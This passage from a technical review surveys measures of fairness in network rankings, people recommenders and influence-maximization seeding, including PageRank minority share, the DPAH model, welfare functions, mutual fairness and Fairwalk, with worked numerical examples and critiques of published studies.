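| 5 | Majority | 0.09 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | Majority | 0.07 | 0.167 | −0.033 |
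| 7 | Majority | 0.06 | 0.143 | −0.057 |
| 8 | Majority | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| 9 | Majority | 0.04 | 0.111 | −0.089 |
| 10 | Minority | 0.03 | 0.200 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient weights the scores from lowest to highest by −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9. The weighted scores add up to 3.42, and dividing by 10 gives 0.34, a moderate value. The errors add up to 0.029, so ME is 0.003. If the two minority members had ranked sixth and ninth instead, ME would be −0.114, well outside the tolerance.

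The ranking in the table passes both group tests. ME is almost zero, and the minority's PageRank is 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20, exactly its share of the population. Yet one minority member has 85% of the group's PageRank, and the other is in tenth and last place. Whether that matters depends on what the ranking is for. One highly ranked member may be enough if the aim is for newcomers to see someone like themselves near the top, but if a high rank brings job offers, that member's rank doesn't help the other. A platform could also meet a φ target by promoting a single celebrity from the group.

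### The cancellation problem

ME is close to zero in the example because over-representation at ranks 2 to 4 offsets under-representation at rank 1 and at ranks 6 to 9. Espín-Noboa and colleagues noticed this in one of their illustrations, a neutral network of 20 nodes. They argue that such a ranking could still be called fair because it favoured each group at some point.

That answer is reasonable if people use every depth of the ranking equally, but few do. An employer who interviews only the top 10% never sees the lower ranks where the error has the opposite sign. The team's results are a better defence, because groups under-represented near the top mostly stayed under-represented until far down the ranking, so there was little error of the opposite sign to cancel. The team also reported the error at each depth separately. However, the averages are taken over ten networks per setting,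 so errors of opposite sign can also cancel between networks.

Averaging the absolute errors would prevent cancellation, and gives 0.094 in the example. But this version penalizes small networks for an unavoidable error, because rank 1 includes only one person and the minority share there must be 0 or 1.

The fixed tolerance causes a separate problem for small minorities. In a large network, if every minority member ranks below every majority member, ME is (1 − f) ln(1 − f), where f is the minority's share. This is −0.18 for a 20% minority, −0.095 for 10% and −0.049 for 5%. The last value is within the tolerance, so a ranking that puts the entire 5% minority at the bottom would count as fair. The scale is also lopsided, since a 10% minority entirely at the top gives an ME of +0.23, more than twice as far from zero as the worst possible result for that minority. Espín-Noboa and colleagues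 didn't simulate minorities below 10%, but applying the measure to smaller groups would need a different tolerance.

### The DPAH model

Espín-Noboa and colleagues needed networks with directed ties, so they extended the homophilic Barabási–Albert model. They call the result DPAH, for directed network with preferential attachment and homophily. It works as follows:

1. Create all n nodes and assign a fraction f_m of them to the minority.
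2. Give each node an activity level from a power-law distribution, so that a few people create many ties and most create few. Each group can have its own exponent, and a lower exponent means more activity.
3. Draw a source node i with probability proportional to its activity.
4. Draw a target node j by the homophilic Barabási–Albert rule, with in-degree in place of degree, and add a tie from i to j.
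5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network has the required density.

The majority's homophily is h_MM and the minority's is h_mm. As in the earlier model, h = 0.5 means no preference. The first 1% of ties can go to anyone, since nobody has followers yet.

Every network had 2,000 people and a density of 0.0015, or about 6,000 ties (three per person). The minority's share ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and both homophily values ranged from 0 to 1, all in steps of 0.1. This gave 605 combinations, with ten networks for each, for a total of 6,050 networks.

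The study ranked every network with PageRank and with Who-to-Follow, Twitter's algorithm for suggesting accounts. For each user, Who-to-Follow runs a random walk that keeps returning to her and collects the accounts it visits most, her "circle of trust". It then ranks the accounts that people in the circle follow but she doesn't. Each user received ten suggestions, and a person's score was the number of users to whom she was suggested.

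Inequality was high in almost every case, with a Gini coefficient of at least 0.6, and it was higher with Who-to-Follow than with PageRank. PageRank was fair on average when both groups were neutral, whatever the minority's size. It was also fair when the groups were equal in size and equally homophilic. When the minority was smaller and the majority was homophilic, the minority had to be more homophilic than the majority to be fairly represented. For example, a 10% minority was under-represented whenever majority homophily (h_MM) was at least 0.7 and at least as high as minority homophily (h_mm). When the majority was heterophilic, minorities were often over-represented. Who-to-Follow showed the same pattern but was rarely fair.

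Espín-Noboa and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict ME for PageRank from the settings. The majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the importance in its predictions, the minority's homophily for 31% and the minority's size for 8%.

They also tested preferential attachment and homophily separately and together. With preferential attachment alone, the Gini coefficient for PageRank was about 0.5 and the ranking was always fair to both groups. With homophily alone, the coefficient was between 0.3 and 0.8 and the ranking was often unfair. With both, the coefficient was between 0.7 and 0.9. When minority members created more ties than majority members, PageRank over-represented the minority at almost every combination of homophily and group size.

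### Comparison with real networks

Espín-Noboa and colleagues tested the model against four real networks. They estimated its settings from these networks, grew synthetic versions with and without each mechanism, and compared the Gini coefficient and ME of the synthetic networks with those of the real ones.

| Network | Nodes | Minority | Estimated h (minority, majority) | Closest model for PageRank |
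|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics citations | 1,853 | Classical statistical mechanics, 38% | 0.96, 0.94 | Preferential attachment only |
| Retweets | 4,971 | Hateful users, 11% | 0.95, 0.58 | Preferential attachment only |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | Left-leaning, 48% | 0.90, 0.92 | DPAH |
| Wikipedia pages of US politicians | 3,159 | Women, 15% | 0.62, 0.59 | DPAH |

They conclude that physicists tend to cite authors who already have many citations, and that people tend to retweet what popular users post. The conclusion about citations is weak, because about 94% of the citations stay within a subfield and a model without homophily would put only about 53% there. That model can still match the Gini coefficient and ME because strong homophily on both sides barely changes a group's PageRank, as with the political books. Agreement on these two measures therefore isn't good evidence of how a network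 grew. For Who-to-Follow, DPAH was the closest model in all four networks.

Only the Wikipedia network has a minority that is a group of people in the sense most fairness tests use. Pages about women make up 15% of its pages and receive 11% of the links.

### People recommenders and feedback

A ranking like PageRank is the same for everyone, but a people recommender gives each user a separate list, so measuring a minority's visibility means counting how often its members appear on other people's lists. This count ignores who sees them, which measures by pair type take into account. In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020) studied a single round of recommendations on real data and on synthetic networks in which they could set the minority's size and homophily. They found that homophily is a key factor in raising or lowering a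 group's visibility.

Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated twenty rounds of recommendations in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, because a single round leaves out feedback. They began with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and counted a tie when one user had posted on another's wall. They split the users by age at 16, which gave a 30% minority. They also made four altered versions of the network, relabelling users and rewiring ties to vary the minority's size and the level of homophily.

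In each round, a random 20% of users each received three suggestions, drawn from friends of friends, and accepted an average of one. Twenty rounds added about 2 million ties to the original 2.8 million, and no ties ended. The team compared four recommenders: the Adamic–Adar index, the SALSA random-walk method behind Who-to-Follow, a collaborative filter like those shops use to suggest products, and a random choice among friends of friends.

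Their measure was the minority's share of all suggestions. They call it exposure, although it counts third place on a list as much as first. A homophilic minority received more than its population share under every recommender. Its share rose quickly and then levelled off with the collaborative filter, was still rising after twenty rounds with SALSA, and grew only a little with the other two. A heterophilic minority received less than its population share. How users chose among the suggestions made little difference.

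Most members of a favoured minority gained nothing, however. In the version with a homophilic 10% minority, the 1% of its members with the most followers (about 500 people out of 50,000) collected more than 75% of the group's suggestions after five rounds. The concentration was similar with SALSA and the collaborative filter, and much milder with Adamic–Adar. As in the ten-person ranking, the group's total was high even though nearly all of its members were invisible.

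Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% by PageRank and tracked how it changed. They grew DPAH networks of 1,000 people with a 30% minority, four for each combination of homophily values. In each of 30 rounds, everyone followed the algorithm's top suggestion and dropped one existing tie at random, so the density stayed constant. They tested five algorithms:

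- personalized PageRank;
- Who-to-Follow;
- two-hops, which suggests the person reachable by the most two-step paths;
- common-followed, which suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user;
- Node2Vec, which places people on a kind of map by means of random walks and suggests the nearest.

With the first three algorithms, the typical change in the minority's visibility was close to zero, but large losses were more common than large gains. Common-followed caused the biggest changes, in both directions. Node2Vec had smaller and more balanced effects, and it was the only one that made follower counts more equal.

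The first three algorithms reduced the minority's visibility most when both groups were heterophilic. But with a heterophilic majority, the minority was mostly over-represented to begin with, so part of the loss may have brought the ranking closer to proportionality. Readers need to know the starting level as well as the change to tell a correction from a harm.

When both groups were homophilic at h = 0.8, the first three algorithms also reduced the minority's visibility, but Fabbri and colleagues report that the minority still gained when both groups were homophilic. The two settings differ greatly in the minority's share of ties. In the Tuenti version, 90% of each group's ties stayed inside it. If both groups are equally active, the minority then receives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all ties, more than its 30% share of the people. In a DPAH network with h = 0.8 for both groups, its share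 of ties tends towards about 17%. The recommenders amplified an advantage in the first case and a disadvantage in the second. Ferrara and colleagues found the same reversal within their own model, where the minority gained when h was 0.9 for the minority and 0.7 for the majority.

They did not check their results on real networks. Potka, Li and colleagues, in *Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations*, criticize this reliance on synthetic data and apply the PageRank measure to real networks. They define the minority by running a community detection algorithm and merging the smallest communities into one group, rather than by a trait such as gender. Some recommenders designed for fairness or diversity made no difference to this group's visibility, while others raised it so much that Potka and colleagues worry about a backlash from the majority.

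### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use a group's share of PageRank as a target. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) describes a method that moves the groups' shares towards a chosen distribution while changing the weights of ties as little as possible. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness*, redirect a limited number of ties to raise a disadvantaged group's share. They set φ to the group's population share by default, but they call a network unfair only if the group's PageRank share is below φ, whereas the 2021 definition also counts a share above φ as unfair. *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs* (2026) studies PageRank fairness mathematically in preferential attachment networks with several groups.

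The share of top ranks is also still in use, and Ferrara reprinted the recommender study in 2026 with the top-10% measure unchanged. Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025), in *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, keep the full profile of the minority's share at every depth instead of averaging it. They call a network model proportional only if the expected share equals the population share at every depth, so errors at different depths can't cancel. This matters for real data because, according to an earlier finding they cite, minorities can be scarce at both the top and the bottom of a ranking by degree. A group concentrated in the middle is under-represented at first and over-represented further down, and a mean error can hide this pattern.

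Shen and colleagues also question whether rankings should aim for proportionality. A disproportionate ranking may be fair if the scores reflect people's true importance, but it is unfair if the groups are equally important and the network data are missing more of the minority's ties than the majority's. They can't tell which is true from the ranking alone, so they estimate the missing ties from repeated observations of the same network and use them to correct the ranking.

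## Measures of who receives information, 2019 to 2026

The choice of seeds, the people first given information to pass on, affects who else receives it. For instance, a health service may be able to train only 15 homeless young people to pass on advice about HIV. Early research on seeds aimed to reach as many people as possible. Two papers from 2019 examined who was reached. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (Tsang, Wilder and colleagues) compared groups, and *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues) compared individuals.

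### The independent cascade model

Both teams modelled the spread of news as an independent cascade, which Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos had used for the same problem in 2003. It works as follows:

1. At the start, only the seeds know the news.
2. Everyone who has just heard it makes one attempt to tell each neighbour who hasn't. Each attempt succeeds with probability p.
3. The newly informed people repeat step 2, until a round informs nobody new.

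With p = 0.1, a seed passes the news to any given friend with probability 10%. A friend of that friend hears it with probability 1% if only one path connects them to the seed. Because cascades vary so much by chance, researchers simulate many of them and define the seeds' reach as the average number of people informed.

Finding the best k seeds is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. The usual substitute is a greedy algorithm, which adds one seed at a time, picking the person who raises reach the most. Kempe and colleagues proved that it achieves at least 63% of the maximum reach. The algorithm doesn't use group labels, but seeds in small groups add little reach, since a seed in an isolated group of 20 can inform at most 20 people.

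### Criteria for groups

Let N be the number of people in the network, N_i the size of group i, and u_i the expected fraction of group i that hears the news. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, list four criteria for a fair choice of k seeds:

- Equality: every group has the same fraction of its members among the seeds.
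- Equity: u_i is the same for every group.
- Maximin: the seeds make the smallest u_i as large as possible.
- Diversity constraint: N_i·u_i ≥ R_i(k_i) for every group. Here k_i is the group's proportional share of the seeds, k·N_i/N, and R_i(k_i) is the largest number of its own members that it could expect to inform with k_i seeds, using only ties inside the group.

Equity also goes by the name demographic parity. The utility gap measures departures from it, as the largest u_i minus the smallest.

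The price of fairness measures how much a fairness criterion reduces reach. Tsang and colleagues divide the best reach without the criterion by the best reach with it, so a price of 1 means no loss. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, instead report the percentage of reach lost.

An invented network has 80 majority members, 20 minority members and five seeds. On its own, the majority could inform 26 of its members with four seeds, and the minority could inform 2 of its members with one seed.

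| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds (majority, minority) | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Majority members reached | 32 (40%) | 24 (30%) |
| Minority members reached | 3 (15%) | 6 (30%) |
| Total reach | 35 | 30 |
| Equality | Met | Not met |
| Diversity constraint | Met | Not met (24 is below 26) |
| Utility gap | 25 points | 0 |
| Smallest u_i, for maximin | 15% | 30% |

Set X is better on reach, equality and the diversity constraint, and set Y is better on equity and maximin. If X has the highest reach possible and Y has the highest reach of any set that satisfies equity, the price of equity is 35/30 = 1.17, or a 14% loss of reach.

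The diversity constraint protects the majority here, because it guarantees each group what it could achieve alone, and a well-connected group can achieve more. *Fair Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2023) turns this yes-or-no test into a number by averaging the groups' percentage shortfalls. For set Y, the majority falls short by 7.7% and the minority by 0%, so the average is 3.8%.

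Rounding can determine whether a very small group has any protection. In a network of 65 people with 15 seeds, the proportional share of a group of four is 0.92 seeds. Tsang and colleagues round this up to one, while Rahmattalabi and colleagues round it down to zero, which leaves the group with no guarantee.

*On influencing the influential* (2021) describes a method that maximizes a campaign's spread while reaching a chosen percentage of a target group, such as women.

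### Welfare functions

Equity has an obvious weakness: informing 10% of each group satisfies it just as well as informing 30% of each. *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (2023) adds that strict equity is hard to achieve and usually costs a lot of reach. Rahmattalabi and colleagues therefore proposed to maximize a welfare function from economics,

W_α = Σ_i N_i u_i^α / α,

where α is below 1 and is not zero. At α = 0 the function becomes Σ_i N_i ln u_i. With α close to 1, the function practically counts people reached. Lower values give more weight to badly served groups, and as α goes to minus infinity only the worst-served group matters, as with maximin.

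In the example, the two seed sets tie at α = −1. Set X scores −(80/0.40 + 20/0.15) = −333.3, and set Y scores −(100/0.30) = −333.3. X scores better for any higher α and Y for any lower one, so choosing between them implies an α above or below −1, even if the person choosing is unfamiliar with α.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues checked the criteria against six principles. One is that helping some groups while harming none should count as an improvement. Another is that a seed set should be preferred to another if it has a smaller utility gap and reaches at least as many people. Exact equity, the diversity constraint and maximin each break at least three principles. Welfare functions satisfy five but can break the one about the utility gap, and they proved that no function satisfies all six on every network. Ties between groups prevent this, because moving a seed from one group to another can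 also change how many people in a third group receive the information.

Tsang and colleagues also found that, in practice, seeds chosen for maximin did surprisingly badly on the diversity constraint, probably because the algorithm placed many of them in poorly connected groups where each extra seed added little. Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau (2020) made it easier to compare criteria by writing them as constraints in one integer program, so that the same solver can apply any of them to the same network. *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (2023) describes this framework as unlikely to work on large networks.

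### Gaps between individuals

Fish and colleagues didn't use group labels. If q_v is the probability that person v hears the news, they summarize the access of n people by the φ-mean,

μ_φ = ((1/n) Σ_v q_v^φ)^(1/φ).

This equals the ordinary average at φ = 1 and approaches the lowest individual probability as φ goes to minus infinity. The formula belongs to the same family as the welfare functions, with φ in place of α, but it applies to people instead of groups. The access gap is the difference in μ between two parts that together make up the whole network.

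The gap can grow even when the worst-off benefit. Suppose that Ann, a seed, can tell Bea, who can tell Cy and Dee, and that p is 0.2. Cy and Dee each hear the news with probability 0.04, while Ann and Bea average 0.6, so the gap is 0.56. Adding Bea, the best second seed, raises Cy and Dee's chances to 0.2, but Ann and Bea are now both certain to know, so the gap widens to 0.8. Fish and colleagues proved that examples like this exist for a very wide class of measures, including the minimum.

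They then considered a weaker requirement. If one part of the network starts behind, and extra seeds could help it without putting it ahead, the best choice of seeds should not benefit only the other part. The minimum is the only φ-mean that guarantees this.

The minimum stays at zero unless every disconnected piece of the network has a seed, and it is hard to maximize even approximately. Fish and colleagues had good results with a simple rule that repeatedly seeds the person with the lowest estimated chance of receiving the information. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) notes that Fish and colleagues tested the rule on only six networks, and compares it with faster methods on a larger collection of networks. Rahmattalabi and colleagues preferred group averages because isolated people are hard to reach.

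### The price of fairness in theory and in data

Tsang and colleagues proved that the price of fairness has no upper limit. Their example for maximin has one seed and a network with two unconnected parts. One part is a star, in which a central person has s neighbours with no other ties. The other is a pair of people, one of whom is a group of her own. Seeding the centre of the star reaches 1 + ps people, but nobody in the one-person group. Maximin requires placing the seed in the pair, which reaches 1 + p people. With p = 0.1 and s = 1,000, the price is 101/1.1, or about 92.

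They then measured the price of fairness on two collections of networks. The first came from surveys of homeless young people in a large US city and recorded birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation. The second was synthetic, built to model an obesity programme in the Antelope Valley in California. Each person in the synthetic networks has a region, ethnicity, age and gender, and similar people are more likely to be connected.

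| | Homeless youth | Antelope Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 4 | 20 |
| People in each | 60–70 | 500 |
| Seeds | 15 | 25 |
| Measured price | About 1.05–1.15 | Mostly below 1.2, but over 1.4 for maximin by region |

Among the homeless youth, the greedy algorithm left at least one sexual-orientation group with almost no information. It gave a small group one seed in one of 30 runs and none in the other 29. Choosing seeds under the diversity constraint reduced violations by about 55–65%. When Tsang and colleagues grouped people in the Antelope Valley networks by both region and ethnicity, the greedy algorithm never reached one of the groups. For gender, however, it did slightly better on maximin than the fair algorithms because men and women were already well mixed.

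The low prices of fairness are encouraging, but the set-up partly explains them. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (2020) shows that the price can never exceed n/k, the number of people divided by the number of seeds, because the k seeds themselves are always informed. In the homeless-youth networks this limit is between 4 and 4.7, so a price of 92 was impossible. The seeds also made up more than a fifth of each network, and at p = 0.1 only one in ten attempts to inform someone else succeeded on average, which leaves less room for the choice of seeds to change the total. Tsang and colleagues report, though, that other values of p and k made little difference.

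Rahmattalabi and colleagues found much larger losses of reach with fewer seeds. They modelled a programme to prepare Sitka, Alaska, for landslides, using a synthetic network of 5,940 people in 16 communities with ties estimated from interviews. The seeds were 2–10% of the population. Maximin reduced reach by more than 40% in some cases, which is a price of about 1.7 in Tsang and colleagues' terms. Different values of α gave a utility gap of 4 points with a 36% loss of reach, or a gap of 26 points with a 5% loss. The losses shrank as the number of seeds grew.

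In separate synthetic networks with three communities, differences in the communities' connectivity reduced reach by up to 25%, while differences in their size reduced it by less than 4%. A group's share of the population is therefore a poor guide to how much reach will be lost by including it.

### When fairer seeding reaches more people

In *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity*, Stoica, Han and Chaintreau (2020) proved that, under a certain condition in a model of a homophilic network, choosing seeds more equitably both makes the result fairer and increases reach. They report that the DBLP co-authorship network often meets this condition.

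This doesn't contradict the price of fairness, which compares the best possible seeds with and without a restriction and so can't fall below 1. Stoica, Han and Chaintreau started from a simpler rule that seeds the most central people. In her 2020 slides, Stoica explains that campaigns rely on centrality because real networks are often only partly known, and that more diverse seeds can reach communities the message would otherwise miss. For example, if the next most popular majority member has 30 friends but the existing seeds already reach 25 of them, a minority member with 12 unreached friends would add more new people.

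How often this happens is unclear. Chowdhary and colleagues tested two seeding rules based on this work, one starting from the most popular people and one from the greedy algorithm. They give precise figures for four settings: a physics citation network, an Antelope Valley network, and a high school network with two values of p. In the eight comparisons, the fairer rules tied on average reach across the two groups in three and had lower reach in the other five.

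### Averages that hide one-sided cascades

All of these criteria except equality use averages over many cascades. Suppose half of the cascades reach everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each group has an average reach of 50%, so equity is perfect, yet every cascade leaves out an entire group.

Chowdhary and colleagues designed a measure that detects this. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of the two groups that hear the news in one cascade. Their mutual fairness is the average of

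1 − |x₁ − x₂|

over all cascades. The one-sided example scores 0. If each group instead had an independent 50% chance of hearing everything or nothing, the score would be 0.5. If the groups always heard the news together, it would be 1.

The formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Chowdhary and colleagues plot each cascade as a point (x₁, x₂), and both groups do equally well on the diagonal. The formula ignores movement along the diagonal, which changes only reach, and counts only the point's distance from the diagonal, |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

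The problem also appears in their simulations on real data. In the strongly homophilic physics network, with six seeds chosen for equity and p = 0.3, many cascades reached almost none of the nodes in one of the two topics. In an Indian village of 90 people grouped by mother tongue, equity improved over part of the range as p rose from 0 to 0.5, while mutual fairness fell sharply. At very low p, almost nobody hears the news, so the groups can differ very little within a cascade.

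Mutual fairness gives a perfect score when nobody receives the information, so Chowdhary and colleagues combine it with reach. A weight β between 0 and 1 sets the importance of fairness, and an algorithm called S3D searches for seeds with a high combined score. Starting from greedy seeds in the physics network, S3D raised mutual fairness from 0.898 to 0.945 but lowered average reach from 31.8% to 25%. The team calls such losses minor, but this one is about a fifth of the original reach. Starting from the most popular seeds, S3D raised fairness from 0.803 to 0.94 and reach from 17.3% to 24%.

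Chance alone also lowers the score when a group is small. In a network of 80 majority and 20 minority members, suppose everyone hears the news independently with probability 0.3. Neither group is at a disadvantage, but x₁ and x₂ will still differ by about 9 percentage points in a typical cascade, for a score of about 0.91. A score from a small network therefore needs to be compared with the score expected from chance alone. Whether one-sided cascades matter also depends on the campaign, because they may even out over a hundred job adverts but cannot do so in a single flood warning.

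### Kullback–Leibler divergence and earth mover's distance

Optimal transport also gives a way to compare when two groups hear the news. The earth mover's distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth and finds the least work, amount times distance, needed to reshape it into another. The older Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

In this invented example, the minority hears the news either slightly late or very late.

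| | Majority | Minority, slightly late | Minority, very late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Day 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Day 10 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Divergence from the majority | | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Earth mover's distance from the majority | | 0.7 days | 6.3 days |

The divergence is the same in both cases because it compares the shares on each day and ignores how far apart the days are. It also becomes infinite if some minority members hear the news on a day when no majority member does. The earth mover's distance avoids both problems and is measured in days, which makes it easy to interpret, but like the divergence it does not show which group is ahead. The divergence is more suitable for categories with no order, such as when comparing the ethnic groups of the seeds with a target distribution.

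### A test of access over time

Wang, Varol and Eliassi-Rad (2022), in *Information access equality on generative models of complex networks*, asked which networks spread news evenly, instead of looking for the best seeds in a given network. In their model, informed people keep passing the news on until everyone knows it, so the groups can differ only in timing. If I_maj and I_min are the informed fractions of the two groups at a given moment, the measure is

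ΔI = (I_maj − I_min)/(I_maj + I_min).

It is 0.2 when 30% of the majority and 20% of the minority know. Positive values mean that the majority is ahead.

The team varied three features of the spread. Transmission between groups was either as likely as within them (0.7) or less likely (0.3). The minority had few, some or most of the ten seeds. The spread was either a simple contagion, in which one informed friend is enough, or a complex contagion, in which at least 10% of a person's friends must already be informed.

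They grew networks of 5,000 people with a 20% minority from several models, including the homophilic Barabási–Albert model and an extension of their own, diversified homophily. In the extension, a newcomer joins as follows:

1. She forms some of her ties by the homophilic Barabási–Albert rule.
2. She chooses the rest from her new contacts' other friends. A candidate from the other group has weight p_d and one from her own group has weight 1 − p_d.
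3. She divides each weight by the difference in degree between the candidate and the contact who leads to them, which favours people of similar popularity. (As printed, the formula has no value when the two degrees are equal.)

The main runs used one tie of each kind, with p_d = 0.6 and homophily h = 0.8. Homophilic networks took longest to reach equality, and diversified ones usually reached it sooner. When most seeds belonged to the minority, the minority led at first, but in some models the majority overtook it partway through if transmission between groups was weaker.

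The diversified networks also took longer to inform everyone, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the ties between groups. That explanation is doubtful when transmission is equally likely along every tie. Ordinary preferential attachment networks also had slightly more ties between groups than chance predicts, yet they had some of the shortest paths. A more likely cause is that every diversified tie closes a triangle, connecting two nodes that already share a neighbor, so information would soon have passed between them anyway.

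Complex contagion changed the role of very popular people, or hubs. With the strongest preferential attachment, access was most equal under simple contagion and least equal under complex contagion. The 10% threshold helps to explain this. One informed friend is enough for anyone with ten friends or fewer, so the threshold only affects people with more than ten, who make up less than 5% of an ordinary preferential attachment network with two ties per newcomer. The experiment therefore mostly tests what happens when hubs are slow to react, and is less informative about news that everyone needs to hear twice.

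Wang and colleagues also used regression to predict ΔI at 40% of the way through the spread. Features of the spread were statistically significant in every experiment, differences in degree between the groups in 80%, and distances in the network in 60%. But the team predicted ΔI with its sign, so their finding that a large share of minority seeds "increases equality" may partly reflect a lead for the minority. Their "high" condition gives a 20% minority at least eight of the ten seeds, which puts ΔI at −0.88 or lower before anyone has passed on the news.

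The three real networks were physics citations, DBLP collaborations and followers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The physics citations took longest to reach equality, and the DBLP collaborations were the most equal.

### News that spreads in group conversations

In all the models so far, news passes between two people at a time. *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* (Laber, Dies and colleagues, 2025) models news spreading in conversations of different sizes, such as direct messages and group chats. Its generator, H3, fixes the number of conversations of each size and group composition, so two-person conversations can be homophilic while larger ones are mixed.

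The rate at which an uninformed member hears the news in a conversation depends on

λ_in·a^ν_in + λ_out·b^ν_out,

where a and b are the numbers of informed members from her own group and the other group. If ν_in is 1.5, two informed members of her own group are 2.8 times as effective as one. If ν_out is 0.5, two from the other group are only 1.4 times as effective as one.

Laber and colleagues rank everyone by when they hear the news and take the earth mover's distance between the majority's ranks and the minority's. In a network of 100 people, the distance is 50 whether every majority member hears before every minority member or the reverse. They therefore add two measures that show which group has the advantage. Acquisition fairness divides the informed share of the minority by the informed share of the whole population. Diffusion fairness compares how long the news takes to spread from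 minority seeds and from majority seeds.

Inequality arose in the simulations when conversations were homophilic and people also passed news more readily within their own group. A modest number of neutral or mixed conversations of one size reduced the inequality created by homophilic conversations of another size. A platform might therefore improve access by encouraging mixed group chats, even if private messages stay segregated. The simulations used synthetic and real data but did not test an intervention on a platform.

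### How far the results depend on the spreading model

Ma and colleagues note that earlier studies of fair seeding widely adopted the independent cascade, so agreement among those studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Results within that model also depend on p, the probability that a person who has heard the news passes it to a given contact. Assuming a single path from the only seed, someone two steps away is a tenth as likely to hear the news as someone one step away if p is 0.1, but half as likely if p is 0.5. Chowdhary and colleagues found that at extreme values of p the news either dies out at the seeds or reaches everyone, so the choice of seeds hardly affects fairness. Differences between criteria appear mainly at intermediate values, and people running a campaign rarely know p in advance.

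The type of model also determines which measures make sense. An independent cascade can die out before reaching everyone, so final reach is meaningful. In Wang and colleagues' model, everyone eventually receives the information, so equity and maximin scores end up perfect whichever seeds are chosen, and only timing can be unfair. A result about final reach therefore can't confirm or refute a result about delay.

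Homophily slowed equal access under most of the conditions Wang and colleagues tried, and it contributed to inequality in the conversations Laber and colleagues studied, whereas the effect of hubs reversed between simple and complex contagion. Advice on whom to seed may be just as sensitive to conditions. For campaigns that have no map of the network, *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) reviews the method of picking people at random and seeding their friends, who tend to be better connected. It also cites Lera and Leng's argument that this strategy, developed for ties between pairs, may not be best when people interact in groups.

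## Measures for friend recommendation, 2019 to 2026

A recommender could make minority members highly visible while showing them only to each other. To detect this, researchers break recommendations down by the groups of the two people involved, for example comparing how often an algorithm suggests minority members to other minority members and to majority members.

### Rates, counts and shares in Fairwalk

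In *Fairwalk*, Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019) looked for bias in the random-walk method node2vec and defined three measures. Let G_ij be the set of ordered pairs in which the algorithm could suggest a member of group j as a friend to a member of group i, and let N_ij be the number of suggestions it makes among these pairs. The recommendation rate for these pairs is P_ij = N_ij/|G_ij|.

- Statistical parity: the variance of the rates P_ij across all pair types.
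- Equality of representation for groups: the variance of the counts N_ij.
- Equality of representation for users: 1/Z minus the average share of group z in a user's suggestions, where Z is the number of groups.

For all three, zero is perfect. Saxena and colleagues call the last two "equality of recommendation".

The first two measures usually conflict, because both can be near zero only when the groups are the same size. In a network of 80 majority and 20 minority members, there are 6,320 ordered pairs within the majority and 380 within the minority. If the algorithm suggests 5% of the pairs of every type, the rates are equal, but it makes 316 suggestions within the majority and 19 within the minority. If it makes 125 suggestions of each type, the counts are equal, but it suggests 33% of the minority pairs and 2% of the majority pairs.

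Both variances also depend on how many suggestions the algorithm makes. Doubling every count quadruples the variances, so they are useful mainly for comparing two algorithms that make the same number of suggestions on the same network.

A worse fault of the user-level measure is that it can give a perfect score to a completely segregated recommender, even though Rahman and colleagues wanted to reduce echo chambers. If the two groups are equal in size and everyone receives suggestions only from their own group, half the users have a share of 1 for group z and the other half have a share of 0. The average is then exactly one half, which counts as no bias. The two variances do detect the segregation.

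The data covered Instagram users in Los Angeles (82,607) and London (53,902), with a tie between any two users who followed each other. The researchers inferred gender and race from profile pictures using Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and kept only users for whom the confidence score of the most likely label was at least 20 percentage points above that of the second. Women made up 62% of both samples, so men were the gender minority.

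Node2vec mostly reproduced the composition of existing friendships. At each step of the random walk, the team's alternative, Fairwalk, first picks one of the groups present among the neighbours, with equal probability for each group, and then picks a random neighbour from that group. If someone has nine majority friends and one minority friend, the walk moves to the minority friend half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

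Fairwalk reduced the variance of the rates by 61–91%, depending on the city and the attribute, and the variance of the counts by 21–36%. The user-level results were more modest. In Los Angeles, the average departure from a 50–50 gender split fell from 10.3 to 6.8 percentage points. In London, node2vec raised it from 9.7 points in the network to 11.2, and Fairwalk only brought it back to 9.5.

Fairwalk was worse at recovering friendships that Rahman and colleagues had hidden, which they consider a sign that it departs from the network's biased growth. They may be partly right, but an algorithm that makes poor suggestions would also recover fewer friendships, and their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

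Saxena and colleagues add accuracy parity, the variance in an algorithm's accuracy across pair types. Accuracy here is the share of pairs, tied or untied, that the algorithm classifies correctly. Accuracy parity is easy to satisfy in a sparse network. In the Los Angeles data, only about one pair in 7,000 has a tie, so an algorithm that never suggested anyone would be more than 99.9% accurate overall and close to that for every pair type.

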